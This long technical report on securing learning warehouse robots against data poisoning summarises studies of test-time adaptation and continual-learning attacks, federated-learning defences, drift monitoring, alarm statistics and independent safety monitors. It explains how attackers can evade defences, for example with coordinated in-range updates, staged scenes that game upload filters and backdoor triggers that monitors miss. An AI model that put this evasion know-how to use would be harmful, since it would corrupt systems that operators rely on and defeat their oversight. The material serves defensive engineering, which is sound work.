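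*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) questions the early results for similar reasons. Su, Li and colleagues argue that a realistic attacker knows only the model's original weights, cannot see other people's data, and has to mix poisoned inputs into a stream that is already running. They object that TePA delivers its poison before adaptation begins. Cong and colleagues also tested mixed streams, where the losses were smaller, as the TENT result shows.

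After comparing attacks under stricter conditions, Su and colleagues concluded that adaptation methods are more robust than researchers had believed. Some risk remains, because the attack they designed for these conditions outperformed the earlier ones. An attacker could also approximate the changing model from its answers and do about as well as with the actual weights. Their tests used image files, so they don't show how well an attack would work with physical objects in front of a robot.

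### Poisoning one task in continual learning

Continual learning means training a model on new tasks or data in succession without starting from scratch. The picking robot does this if each week's training begins from last week's adapter. The usual difficulty is forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what the model learned from the old data.

Poisoned data can make forgetting worse. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker control of the data for one task, but no access to the model or to any other task. They split CIFAR-100 into a first task of 50 classes and five tasks of ten, then applied ordinary blur to images in the fourth task and left every label correct. The figures below show final accuracy on all 100 classes.

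| Training method | Clean data | All ten classes blurred | Five of the ten blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 68.1% | 57.4% | 62.6% |
| One at a time, keeping the old model's answers (LwF) | 48.8% | 39.1% | 39.9% |
| One at a time, protecting important weights (EWC) | 33.9% | 32.9% | 31.8% |
| One at a time, with 2,000 stored examples | 47.4% | 40.6% | 43.7% |

Total accuracy fell in every row. With joint training or stored examples, the loss was almost entirely within the poisoned classes, but LwF also lost accuracy on other tasks. In a smaller test on CIFAR-10, blurring one class in the third task reduced LwF's final accuracy from 62.3% to 43.8% on earlier tasks and from 63.9% to 50.2% on later tasks.

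The stored examples were all clean, which Pawlak and colleagues call unrealistic to guarantee. The picking-robot maker can come closer to that guarantee by supplying the examples itself, from the recordings it used to tune the policy.

The attacker also had to blur nearly all the images in the chosen classes, since blurring 80% of them did much less harm than blurring all of them. This would be hard with common cardboard boxes, which a robot might pick thousands of times a week. It would be much easier with an item picked ten times a week, because one person could interfere with all ten picks.

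Testing on the new data does not expose this kind of attack. Pawlak and colleagues held out some of each task's images for testing, but in a poisoned task those images were blurred too. The model scored reasonably well on them and much worse on clean images. A robot that tests each week's adapter on picks from the same week would have the same problem.

### Rare and frequent attacks

The frequency of an attack can matter more than its strength. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) analyse methods that penalise changes to the previous weights while learning each new task. They call attacks infrequent if their total number stays fixed as tasks accumulate, and frequent if they affect a constant share of all tasks. An attack is bounded if its size grows more slowly than the number of tasks. They also distinguish attacks that push the data in a consistent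 direction from those whose effects average out to zero.

| Frequency | Size | Direction | What they prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Consistent push | No method of this kind can guarantee that the error disappears |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No method of this kind can guarantee that the error disappears |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | The error shrinks towards zero if a check discards suspicious updates |
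| Frequent | Bounded | Averages out | The error shrinks towards zero, and a special defence can speed this up |

A simplified version of their proof explains the first row. Suppose a robot starts with the correct grip force for a box, 20 newtons, and an attacker interferes with every training session so that the training data gives 22. If each session moves the robot halfway to the value in the data, its error is 1 newton after one session, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, approaching 2. Smaller steps slow this drift, but the error still approaches 2. The robot can avoid the error only if it stops learning, but then it cannot correct its own mistakes.

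The attack in this example looks exactly like a real change in the boxes. A robot therefore needs information from outside its training data, such as a reference test or a fixed limit on force.

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose a check that compares the two latest updates after removing the influence of older ones. If the comparison gives an unusually high score, the system discards both updates because it cannot identify which was poisoned. Under their assumptions, the error from attacks is at most proportional to K²/T for K attacks over T tasks. For ten attacks, the limit is therefore one-tenth as high over 1,000 tasks as over 100. The guarantee covers a linear model with the same correct answer for every task, and an attacker who alters the training answers but not the inputs.

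The check was also tested on image classifiers, with ten of 100 tasks poisoned at random. It detected every attack, and on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Accuracy alone gave little sign of the poisoning in that test. iCaRL, a method that stores examples, handled these rare attacks better than EWC, but it did worse than the weight-penalty methods when attacks were frequent.

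The full version of the check is too large for the picking robot. It stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, which comes to around 600 terabytes for a 20-megabyte adapter with about ten million 16-bit weights. An approximation that keeps one value per weight instead of a full matrix would need about 100 megabytes, but the published guarantee may not apply to it.

### Limits on which weights move, and how far

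The maker can turn these findings into a weekly procedure. The robot trains a candidate adapter on filtered data within fixed limits, tests it, saves a signed snapshot, and returns to an approved state on a schedule.

The limits should keep the base policy frozen, let training change only the adapter, and cap the adapter's distance from its approved starting point. If the maker allows a distance of 2 and a week's training produces a change of 5, the robot can multiply the whole change by 0.4, which brings it back to the limit and keeps its direction. As with the limits in an advance approval, the robot has to measure from the approved state, not from last week's adapter, and the maker has to test adapters at the cap.

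For input statistics, the robot can combine the averages from training with those from current images. Wu and colleagues found that putting 60% of the weight on the training averages reduced their attack's success without lowering accuracy on ImageNet-C. When they also used models trained to resist altered images, 20 malicious images in a batch of 200 succeeded about 20% of the time. With the resistant models alone, 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

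Resistance training was also the only one of four defences that worked against TePA. It reduced ordinary accuracy and made each round of training take about 13 times as long. The maker would do this training once, in its own data centre.

Tighter limits can reduce one kind of damage while increasing another. When Pawlak and colleagues made Learning without Forgetting (LwF) preserve its old outputs more strongly, the loss on later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but the loss on earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1. The distance cap therefore needs to be used with the other controls.

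### Filtering what the robot learns from

The simplest filter ignores images for which the model's prediction has low confidence. Su and colleagues identify this filter and training on several altered copies of each image as promising protections. But they also designed an attack that leads the model towards confident wrong answers, and the filter would let the attack's images through. Compressing, resizing or simplifying the images did not stop the TePA attack.

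The robot has an advantage over these image classifiers because it can check the result of a pick. It could learn from a pick only if the barcode and the weight in the gripper match the order. A person would then have to fool two sensors as well as the camera.

The maker should also limit how much any one item, place or hour contributes. If a robot trains on 2,000 picks a week and no kind of item can supply more than 40, one kind makes up at most 2% of the data. For rare items, a minimum number of examples matters too. The robot could wait until it has 50 examples from several different days before learning from any of them, so that one person could not supply the whole set in an afternoon. This would delay some useful learning by weeks.

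The median is a safer running summary than the mean. Suppose a camera takes 100 images with a brightness of 60, then someone shines a torch at it for ten more, each with a brightness of 250. The mean rises to about 77, but the median stays at 60. *MedBN* (2024) proposes using the median in test-time adaptation to withstand malicious inputs.

### Testing the candidate before using it

The robot should train the candidate separately while the current adapter keeps working. It can then compare the two on cases the maker recorded and signed. These cases must come from outside the week's training data, for the reason Pawlak and colleagues found. They should include common and rare items, and situations in which the robot must stop. If the robot takes half a second per case, 1,000 cases take about eight minutes, which fits into a charging break.

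The candidate adapter should also be tested against the approved policy without any adapter. If it performs no better, the robot should discard it, since it adds risk without benefit. The test can miss an attack on one particular object, and recorded images cannot show how the arm would behave after its first movement, so safety limits outside the model must still apply.

An unusually large change in a model can also be a sign of an attack. Pawlak and colleagues measured how far a model's internal activity moved during a task and compared this with the movement during a task they knew to be clean. If the movement was too large, the system restored the weights it had saved before the task. The check caught 80% of attacks that blurred every class in a task and 60% of those that blurred half the classes, and it wrongly rejected about 2% of clean tasks.

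The published percentages match a test set of about 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones, so the true false-alarm rate could be several times higher. Even at 2%, a check on 5,000 weekly adapters would reject about 110 good ones each week. That rate is tolerable if the robot keeps last week's adapter, but not if an engineer has to investigate every alarm.

### Signed snapshots

Before switching to the candidate, the robot saves the current adapter, its statistics and its stored memory as one snapshot. The robot's security chip signs the snapshot's hash. As with a supplier's model, the signature does not prove that the contents are harmless.

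The maker must keep snapshots for longer than an attack is likely to go unnoticed. If a robot keeps four weekly snapshots and the poisoning began six weeks ago, all four may be affected. At 20 megabytes each, monthly copies kept for a year add only 240 megabytes. The last resort is the approved policy with no adapter, because nothing at the site has influenced it.

An intruder could also try to restore a poisoned snapshot after the maker has withdrawn it. The robot therefore needs to check a signed list of withdrawn snapshots whenever it loads one. If the maker keeps the filtered picks used to train each adapter, it can remove the suspect ones and retrain, instead of losing everything the robot learned in those weeks.

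### Scheduled resets

Scheduled resets limit damage that nobody has noticed. If a robot returns to the approved policy every four weeks, a poisoned adapter can last four weeks at most. Su and colleagues found some support for a gradual version, in which the software resets randomly chosen weights to their original values as the model learns. If it reset a random 10% of the weights each week, about 65% would have been reset at least once after ten weeks.

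A reset robot performs worse until it has trained a new adapter. Suppose it succeeds on 93% of picks with no adapter and 96% with one, and needs a week to train a replacement. At 1,000 picks a day, each reset causes about 210 extra failures, which averages 7.5 a day with a reset every four weeks and 2.5 a day with a reset every 12 weeks. Resetting a quarter of a site's robots each week would spread out the extra failures and let the maker compare newly reset robots with those that have learned for longer.

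A robot would recover much faster from a reset of its input statistics than from an adapter reset. The statistics-only model in the TePA tests needed about 500 clean images to recover, which a robot adapting to one image per second would collect in just over eight minutes. The maker could therefore reset these statistics every time the robot charges. Retraining the robot on its old picks right after an adapter reset would avoid the week of poorer work, but it would also bring back any poisoned picks the filter had missed.

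## Learning from a whole fleet of devices

So far, each picking robot has learned only from its own site. If one warehouse receives a new kind of shrink-wrap in June and another receives it in August, the second warehouse's robots have to learn to handle it from scratch. The maker can avoid this by training one shared model on the experience of the whole fleet, but then someone who corrupts what the robots learn at one site may affect all 40.

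### Sending data or sending model changes

In central retraining, devices send recordings to the maker, which trains a new model in its own data centre and sends it to every device. In federated learning, each device trains on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's weights. A server combines the changes into one new model.

| | Central retraining | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|
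| What leaves the device | Camera images, movements and outcomes | Changes to weights |
| What the maker can inspect | Every example | The changes, unless the system hides them |
| Main privacy concern | Images of workers and customers' goods leave the site | A change can reveal some of the data behind it |
| Undoing a bad contribution | Delete the recordings and retrain | Return to an earlier model and repeat the later rounds |

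The standard way to combine the changes is federated averaging. Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

new weights = old weights + η × (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_kΔ_k) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_k)

Here Δ₁ is the change from device 1, n₁ is the number of examples device 1 trained on to produce it, k is the number of devices taking part, and η is a step size that the server chooses. Suppose η is 1 and two robots take part. For one weight, a robot that trained on 300 picks sends a change of +0.2, and a robot that trained on 100 picks sends a change of −0.2. The server raises the weight by (300 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2) / 400 = 0.1. The devices then download the new model and start another round.

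If the robots report their own example counts, a compromised one could claim three million picks and outweigh the rest. The server should check the counts against the warehouse's order records or give every robot equal weight.

### What robot and vehicle makers say they do

The robot and vehicle makers that have described their methods in the most detail use central retraining. Physical Intelligence, a US robotics company, has people label the outcome of each run and sometimes take control to correct a mistake. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in *π∗0.6* that training on these runs more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved their failure rate. One of the tasks was assembling boxes that a factory used for packaging.

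The Chinese company AgiBot has gone further in connecting robots to continuous training. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which robots upload each attempt at a task to a cloud server, receive new weights within seconds or tens of seconds, and switch to them between attempts. According to *Physical AI*, one robot took about 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four robots took 72. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) then trained one model on 16 two-armed robots, which reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks.

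The largest of these experiments used 96 robots. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu et al., 2026) reports that success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3% (95 to 118 of 120 trials). The trials used two robots that had collected none of the training data. Operators still had to label every attempt and reset the scene, so the set-up was closer to a training centre than to 40 customers' warehouses. Each phone-packaging attempt produced 1.58 GB of data, about 80 times the size of a picking robot's adapter.

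Car makers select which driving data to upload. Rivian says its cars send pre-tagged driving events to its cloud, where software labels them for training its driving model. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* explains that a smaller version of the model then returns to the cars as an over-the-air update. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate model, the Critic, that flags poor driving by the company's driverless cars. Waymo generates better alternatives for those moments, trains on them, tests the retrained model in simulation, and releases it only after a safety review. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company adds that feedback from riders and communities helps it find cases to examine. These company accounts give no figures for how often a bad recording gets into the training data.

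Version 4.3 of the grasping policy needed a week of release tests, and there is no time for such tests when new weights arrive within seconds. Fast updates may suit a supervised training site. For robots in customers' warehouses, the maker should collect data continuously but put each retrained model through the usual tests and staged rollout.

Federated learning for robots is mainly a research subject. *FLAME* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for robot arms, called it "relatively unexplored". The main motive is privacy. *FedVLA* (2025) points out that training samples often come from people's homes. *ForgeVLA* (2026) deals with sites that have recordings of a robot's movements but no record of the instructions it was given. Software on the device picks the most likely instruction from a fixed list. If it picks the wrong one, the robot trains on a mislabeled example that the maker never sees.

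### How one robot can outweigh 99 others

Plain averaging does not limit how far one contributor can move the result. Suppose 100 robots take part in a round and count equally, and the model is already good, so the honest robots' changes to one model weight average about zero. An attacker who controls one robot wants to move that weight by 2. Sending a change of 2 would move the average by only 0.02, but sending 200 would move it by 2, and all 100 robots would receive the attacker's value.

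The server can also limit the size of each change, scaling down any whose overall size exceeds the limit. With a limit of 2, the server reduces the change of 200 to 2, and the shared weight moves by 2/100 = 0.02. One robot among 100 therefore cannot move the result by more than one hundredth of the limit in a round.

A group of compromised robots can still succeed. If 20 of the 100 robots each send a change of 2, the shared weight moves by 0.4 per round and reaches the attacker's target after five rounds, compared with 100 rounds for a single robot. If the change harms ordinary picks, the honest robots' own training corrects it. That training may not correct a backdoor, because the trigger never appears in their data.

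An attacker may be able to take control of 20 robots without breaking into each one. The roughly 6,000 Yarbo yard robots shared one administrator password, and a similar flaw in the picking robots could give an attacker control of the whole fleet. An attacker might also register robots that do not exist. Hardware attestation makes fake robots harder to register and can reveal changed software on real ones, but it can't detect a person placing misleading boxes in front of a robot that is working normally.

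### Comparing the defences

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through | Effect on an honest site with unusual conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size limit | One huge change | Many small changes in the same direction | Its large corrections take more rounds |
| Median, or an average without the extremes | Extreme values from a minority | Coordinated values inside the normal range | The server may ignore it |
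| Noise added after a size limit | The influence of one or a few robots | Large groups and patient attackers | Its contribution may disappear in the noise |
| Rejecting contributors unlike the rest | Random or crude changes | Changes that resemble normal ones | The server may reject it |
| Reducing the weight of near-identical contributors | One attacker using many robots | Attackers who vary their changes | Similar robots at one site may look like an attack |
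| Testing each change on the maker's own data | Damage to tasks in the test | Backdoors whose trigger is not in the test | The server may reject it if the test omits its conditions |

The median limits the effect of extreme values well. Suppose 80 honest robots send values spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 20 compromised robots send 1. The median moves from 0 to about 0.25, and it would move by the same amount if the 20 robots each sent a million. The attackers can still shift the median in every round, and the shift is larger when the honest robots' values are more spread out.

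Noise protects against a single robot only for a while. With the size limit of 2, one robot adds at most 0.02 to the average. If the server adds random noise of about 0.05 each round, nobody could notice the robot's effect in that round. But if the robot pushes in the same direction every time, its effect adds up to 2 after 100 rounds, while the noise partly cancels itself out and adds up to only about 0.5. More noise would hide the attack for longer but make the model worse for everyone.

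*GuardFed* (2025) warns that many robust averages protect much less well when contributors' data differ, especially against attackers who adapt to the defence. It cites an attack that bypassed many defences and reduced the shared model's performance by up to 20%. It also describes newer methods that evaluate each contribution and have resisted attacks better than purely statistical methods.

Differences between sites are normal for the picking robots. Suppose 39 warehouses need no change to a weight, and a cold store with frosted packaging needs a change of 3. A plain average across the 40 sites gives 0.075, and a median gives 0. Neither helps the cold store much, so its correction belongs in the local adapters. If its robots keep their own adapters, using a median does them little harm. The new shrink-wrap is a harder case because it will eventually reach most warehouses. A median would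 not reflect the first site's experience until about half the sites had the same problem. With central retraining, an engineer could look at the recordings and decide that the change matters.

The maker could combine size-limited changes within each warehouse and then take the median of the 40 warehouse results. An attacker would then need to influence about 20 warehouses to control the outcome, and a large warehouse would count no more than a small one.

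### Hiding contributions and inspecting them

The model change a device sends to the server can reveal some of the device's training data. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the total of all the changes without seeing any single one. Pairs of devices agree on secret random numbers, which one device adds to its change and the other subtracts, so the numbers cancel in the total.

Suppose robots A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 4 to a server. A and B agree on the secret number 10, A and C on 7, and B and C on 5. A sends 2 + 10 + 7 = 19, B sends 3 − 10 + 5 = −2, and C sends 4 − 7 − 5 = −8. The server adds these and gets 9, the correct total, because the secret numbers cancel. Real systems choose the secret numbers so that each message looks random.

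Hiding each contributor's change from the server protects the warehouse's data but stops most of the defences from working. The server can't measure the size of each change, take a median or compare contributors. If A sends 200 instead of 2, the server receives only a larger total.

Each robot can get around this conflict by attaching a cryptographic proof that reveals only that its change is within the size limit. This stops oversized changes, but not harmful changes from a group of robots that each stay within the limit. *PRoVeFL* (2026) proposes a way of combining changes that is meant to be private, robust and verifiable.

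The server can also apply secure aggregation to small groups and compare the group totals. With 50 groups of 100 robots, it could take the median of the 50 totals without seeing any individual robot's change. But if the size of each change isn't limited, one compromised robot can corrupt its whole group's total. If the server assigns robots to groups at random, an attacker would need only about 35 of the 5,000 robots, or 0.7%, to reach half the groups. Smaller groups would tolerate more compromised robots but reveal more about each robot.

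A third option is to combine the changes inside a protected area of a processor, where even the server's operator cannot read them. The processor can then check their sizes, calculate a median and attest to which program it ran. *DIST-FL* (2026) proposes improvements to the security of this approach. Customers would have to trust the processor's maker and the program, and a flaw in the processor or the program could expose every contribution.

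For a robot maker with 40 business customers, the simplest solution may be a contract that lets the maker inspect model changes for poisoning and requires it to delete them after a fixed period. This is less realistic for a company with a million household robots, which would have a stronger reason to pay for the cryptography.

### Attacks on fleets that also adapt in use

Some proposed systems combine federated learning with test-time adaptation, so each device sends its adjustments to the server. Poisoned images on one device can therefore affect other devices that never saw them.

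Iftee and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with ten simulated devices, five of them malicious. The attacker saw only the shared model and the malicious devices' own data. The attacker poisoned half the images in each malicious device's batch, keeping the poisoned images' internal statistics close to those of normal images. The test images had the most severe level of disturbance. The devices adapted with TENT or CoTTA, which updates more of the model. The figures below show accuracy with federated averaging, and the last two columns cover only the honest devices.

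| Adaptation method | Test | No attack | Attack, devices share changes | Attack, devices do not share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | CIFAR-10-C | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.0% |
| TENT | CIFAR-100-C | 68.1% | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| CoTTA | CIFAR-10-C | 81.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| CoTTA | CIFAR-100-C | 65.9% | 50.7% | 61.7% |

The last column shows results without sharing, so the poison could not reach the honest devices. Accuracy with CoTTA was still several points lower in that column than in the runs without an attack, so the attack probably did not cause all the reported loss. Comparing the two attack columns gives a fairer estimate of the damage from sharing, about 3 to 4 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11 to 12 on CIFAR-100-C.

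A frozen model scored 53.2% on the honest devices' CIFAR-100-C images, so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of adapting with TENT and left CoTTA less accurate than the frozen model. Without an attack, sharing changed accuracy by less than half a point compared with each device adapting alone, so in this experiment it added a risk and brought almost no benefit.

The share of malicious devices was very high. Half the picking-robot fleet would be 2,500 robots, which an attacker could reach only through a flaw common to many of them. Iftee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as they added malicious devices. They got nearly identical results with four ways of combining changes, but did not test a median or another average designed to resist poisoning. They used small pictures and simulated devices, so the results don't show how much the attack would harm a robot fleet.

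The picking-robot maker can avoid this route by keeping each robot's input statistics and other test-time adjustments on that robot. The robots would share only changes trained on picks that the barcode and weight confirmed.

### Filtering and tracing data for central retraining

With central retraining, the maker can examine the data before using it and must mainly decide which recordings to keep. Yu and colleagues use the operator's label for this, and the model imitates movements only from successful attempts. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches for similar moments in successful attempts. It then trains the model on the ten closest matches more often.

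This keeps failed movements out of the training data, but failures still affect which scenes training emphasises. Someone who repeatedly made robots fail in one corner of a warehouse could increase the emphasis on that scene. A success label means only that the robot finished the task. A robot might pack a phone correctly while swinging its arm too close to a worker, so the maker should also reject recordings in which the robot exceeded its limits on speed, force or space.

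Other makers also train on failures. Amin and colleagues use both good and bad attempts, and a second model estimates which actions brought the robot closer to finishing. The policy learns from all of these actions, each labeled good or bad. This uses more of the data, but errors in the second model could label a harmful action as good.

Pan and colleagues also mix new recordings with a fixed set of human demonstrations. New fleet data supply between 20% and 80% of the training samples for each task, so the demonstrations, which nobody at a customer's site can alter, always have some influence. A cautious maker could limit the fleet data's share to well below 80%.

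Selecting unusual events for upload can help an attacker by making staged events a larger share of the data. Makers want recordings of rare cases, and *WOD-E2E* (2025) describes how Waymo's researchers used rules and an AI model to find them in driving logs covering millions of miles. Suppose the picking robots make five million picks a day and upload the 5,000 strangest. If a person stages 50 strange picks and the filter selects them all, they make up 0.001% of the day's picks but 1% of the uploaded data. Huang and colleagues hijacked simulated robot models with that share of poisoned demonstrations, though their attack also required control of the training procedure. The maker should therefore limit how many recordings one site can supply, and have a person review groups of similar recordings from the same place.

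Each recording also needs information about its origin. Yu and colleagues' system tags every attempt with identifiers for the attempt and the program running the robot, and labels the robot's instructions with the version of the model that produced them. These tags help the system recover from crashes, but a maker could also use them to investigate poisoning. The maker should add the site, the time, the person or program that supplied the label, and a hash signed by the robot's security chip, although the signature would not reveal that someone had staged the scene.

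The maker then needs a list of the recordings used to train each model version. If it discovers that someone has been interfering with robots at one warehouse since 3 March, it can find every model trained on that site's recordings from that date onward and retrain without them. It must also check recordings from other warehouses. Robots running an affected model may have repeated its faulty behavior during successful picks, and the next model would learn that behavior from those recordings. The maker can use the model version marked on each recording to identify which ones to leave out.

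## Monitoring products in use and responding to faults and attacks

The maker can leave poisoned recordings out of the next model only if it learns that someone poisoned them. Its staff cannot watch 5,000 robots in 40 warehouses in person, so they depend on the records each robot keeps and sends back. Good records help them notice when a robot starts to behave differently and find every affected robot when someone discloses a flaw.

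### What each robot should record

| Record | When | What the maker can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model files, adapter and software | At each start and each change | Whether the robot runs what the maker approved, and whether it contains a faulty component |
| Settings, including which network services are on | At each change | Whether an attacker could reach a flaw on this robot |
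| Input statistics, such as image brightness and sharpness | Hourly totals | Whether the camera or the surroundings have changed |
| Refused instructions, and actions that a safety limit overrode | Each time | Whether the model is attempting dangerous movements more often |
| Pick results, confirmed by barcode and weight | Hourly totals | Whether performance is falling |
| Updates, including failed and reversed ones | Each time | Which versions the robot has run, and when |
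| Remote sessions | Each time | Who controlled the robot, and what they did |

Makers should monitor overridden actions because a limit on force can hide a failing model. The arm stops before anything breaks, so nobody complains. If the limit normally stops each robot's arm three times a day but stops one robot's arm 40 times, the maker should investigate even if no accident has happened.

Some makers add these records only after a problem. Yarbo's yard robots shared one administrator password and had a remote-access channel that owners could not switch off in the settings. After the flaws became public, Yarbo promised to log actions and control remote sessions more tightly, according to Xakep's *Исследователь нашел бэкдор и множество уязвимостей в газонокосилках-роботах* (2026), a Russian account of the case.

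Robots produce too much data to send all of it. If each pick produces 2 MB of images, an average warehouse of 125 robots making 1,000 picks a day each would produce 250 GB a day, which takes more than five hours to send on a 100-megabit connection. A daily summary of 50 KB per robot adds up to 250 MB for a fleet of 5,000 robots. Each robot can therefore send the summary and keep the images on its own disk, where 30 days of them take up 60 GB. It uploads only the images from around an unusual event.

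Privacy is another reason to limit the data a maker keeps. Camera images show workers, and voice commands record their speech. Even hourly pick totals can reveal how fast the person beside the robot works. The maker and each customer should agree on who may open stored recordings and for what purpose, and the maker should delete them after a fixed time. However, a maker that deletes images after 30 days cannot check what a robot saw two months ago, so it may never find out how someone poisoned an old adapter.

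A robot with no connection has to store its records until it reconnects or a technician collects them. Each new entry can include the hash of the previous one, so that altering or deleting an old entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. An intruder who controls the robot could still rewrite the whole chain unless a copy of its latest hash is already stored elsewhere. The maker should also follow up when reports stop, for example by calling the warehouse if a robot there normally reports every day and misses three days.

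### Detecting drift

To detect drift, the maker compares recent inputs with the inputs from a period when the robot worked well. One common measure is the population stability index, which banks use to check credit-scoring models. The maker sorts the images into groups, for example by brightness, and adds up this quantity over the groups:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

| Brightness | Share during the approval tests | Share this week | Contribution |
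|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 10% | 30% | 0.22 |
| Medium | 60% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Bright | 30% | 20% | 0.04 |

The total is 0.28. Identical shares would give zero, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large shift.

Performance can also fall so slowly that each day looks normal. A robot that fails 5% of 1,000 daily picks has about 50 failures a day, and chance usually moves that number by about seven. If a worn gripper raises the average to 57, most days still fall within the normal range. The maker can instead keep a running total, adding each day's failures minus 53.5 and never letting the total drop below zero, and raise an alarm when it passes 35. This method, called a cumulative sum, would detect the worn gripper after about ten days on average. It would raise a false alarm on a healthy robot about once in two and a half years, which is still about five false alarms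 a day across the fleet.

Neither measure shows the cause. Darker images could come from short winter days, a camera knocked downwards by a trolley, a dirty lens, or someone dimming an aisle so that the robot learns from bad pictures. The maker can narrow this down by fixing a printed test card beside each charger, lit by its own lamp, and having the robot photograph the card whenever it charges.

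| Cause | Other robots at the site | Image of the test card |
|---|---|---|
| Winter daylight | Change in the same way | Unchanged |
| Knocked camera | No change | Card appears in a different place |
| Dirty lens | No change | Blurred |
| New packaging | Change when they handle it | Unchanged |
| Someone staging misleading scenes | Change if they pass the same spot | Unchanged |

New packaging and staged scenes give the same results, so a person has to look at the stored images or visit the aisle to tell them apart. The time of the change can also help, especially if it matches an update, a delivery or a remote session.

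An attack may also cause no drift. A trigger object that appears in one picture out of several thousand barely changes the weekly averages, and targeted attacks like the one by Wu and colleagues leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. If a drift monitor raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that nobody has attacked the robot.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the maker runs one automatic check a day on each of its 5,000 robots. The check wrongly flags 1% of healthy robots and catches 90% of compromised ones. If an attacker controls one robot, the check produces about 50 false alarms a day and an average of 0.9 real ones, so about 1.8% of alarms are real. At half an hour each, the alarms take about 25 hours of engineers' work a day, and the engineers will probably start closing them without investigating them.

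| Situation | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 50 | 0.9 | 1.8% |
| Stricter check: 0.1% false alarms, catches 60% | 5 | 0.6 | 11% |
| Two independent checks, each with 1% false alarms and 90% detection | 0.5 | 0.81 | 62% |
| Two checks, but half the first one's false alarms also trigger the second | 25 | 0.81 | 3% |
| One check, 500 compromised robots | 45 | 450 | 91% |

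A second check helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons from the first. When the drift monitor flags a robot, the robot could automatically run its current adapter on the maker's signed test cases. These cases don't use the robot's camera, so a dirty lens would set off the drift monitor but wouldn't make the robot fail the test. A second check that also examined camera images would share many of the drift monitor's false alarms, so it would help much less.

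Requiring both checks to agree lowers detection from 90% to 81%. Repeating the checks daily may catch a compromised robot that was missed by chance, but the robot will pass every day if the attack does not affect the test cases.

The maker can also look for clusters of alarms at one site. A warehouse with 125 robots would average 1.25 false alarms a day. If false alarms were independent, seven or more in a day at any one of the 40 warehouses would happen by chance only about once in 11 weeks. A cluster that large suggests a shared cause, such as an attack on the site's network or new lamps.

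### Safety monitors that do not depend on the model

An engineer takes hours to answer an alarm, but a robot arm can hit someone in less than a second. The robot therefore needs automatic protection that still works if the learned model is wrong or an attacker has replaced it.

The simplest protection is a set of fixed limits on speed, force and movement space. A separate program reads each motor command and reduces any value above the limit. This check doesn't depend on why the model issued the command.

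A more flexible arrangement, called runtime assurance, lets the learned policy move the arm as long as a simple backup controller could still stop it in time. Suppose the arm moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and slows by 5 m/s every second. It travels 0.1 m before braking and 0.1 m while braking, and stops after 0.3 seconds. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.48 m in that time. With 0.1 m added for sensor error, the monitor has to take over when the person is about 0.8 m away. At half the speed, 0.5 m is enough, so the monitor can slow the arm first and stop it only if the person keeps coming.

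The policy may have three billion weights, but the backup controller uses only a few numbers, so engineers can prove that it stops the arm in time. Worn brakes, a heavier load or a blocked distance sensor would make the proof's assumptions false, so the robot should test its brakes and sensors every day.

An attacker who takes over the main computer must not be able to switch off the monitor or release the emergency stop. Xakep reports that a remote operator could release the physical emergency stop on Yarbo's robots, and that the researcher Andreas Makris steered someone else's mower towards a journalist lying in front of it. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that anyone on the internal Wi-Fi of the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use, could steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. The Spanish agency INCIBE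 had reported no fix for this flaw. For the picking robots, the maker should run the monitor on a separate processor with no network connection and allow only a person standing at the robot to release the stop.

Fixed limits don't account for what the robot is doing, so a slow, gentle movement that puts a spray can on a heater breaks none of them. Plan checkers try to catch such dangers by predicting what a sequence of actions will lead to.

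Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) tested *PROTEA*, a checker for robots whose planner writes out its steps, such as walking to the kitchen and picking up a cup. Harmful steps can look innocent on their own. For example, a robot might pour bleach into a cup, do several unrelated things, and later serve coffee in the same cup. PROTEA first cuts the description of the room down to the objects involved in the plan. A language model then checks each action in turn, using a record of what has happened so far. If it accepts the action, another call to the model predicts how the room will change and updates the record. The robot stops at the first action the model labels malicious.

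The researchers started with 750 ordinary household plans from the VirtualHome simulator and inserted 91 hand-written harmful behaviours. In the easiest cases the harmful steps were consecutive, and in the hardest at least five ordinary steps separated them. They also tested a simpler method in which the model reads the whole plan once. Precision is the share of flagged plans that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful plans that the checker flagged.

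| Model acting as checker | Whole plan at once: precision | Whole plan at once: recall | Step by step: precision | Step by step: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

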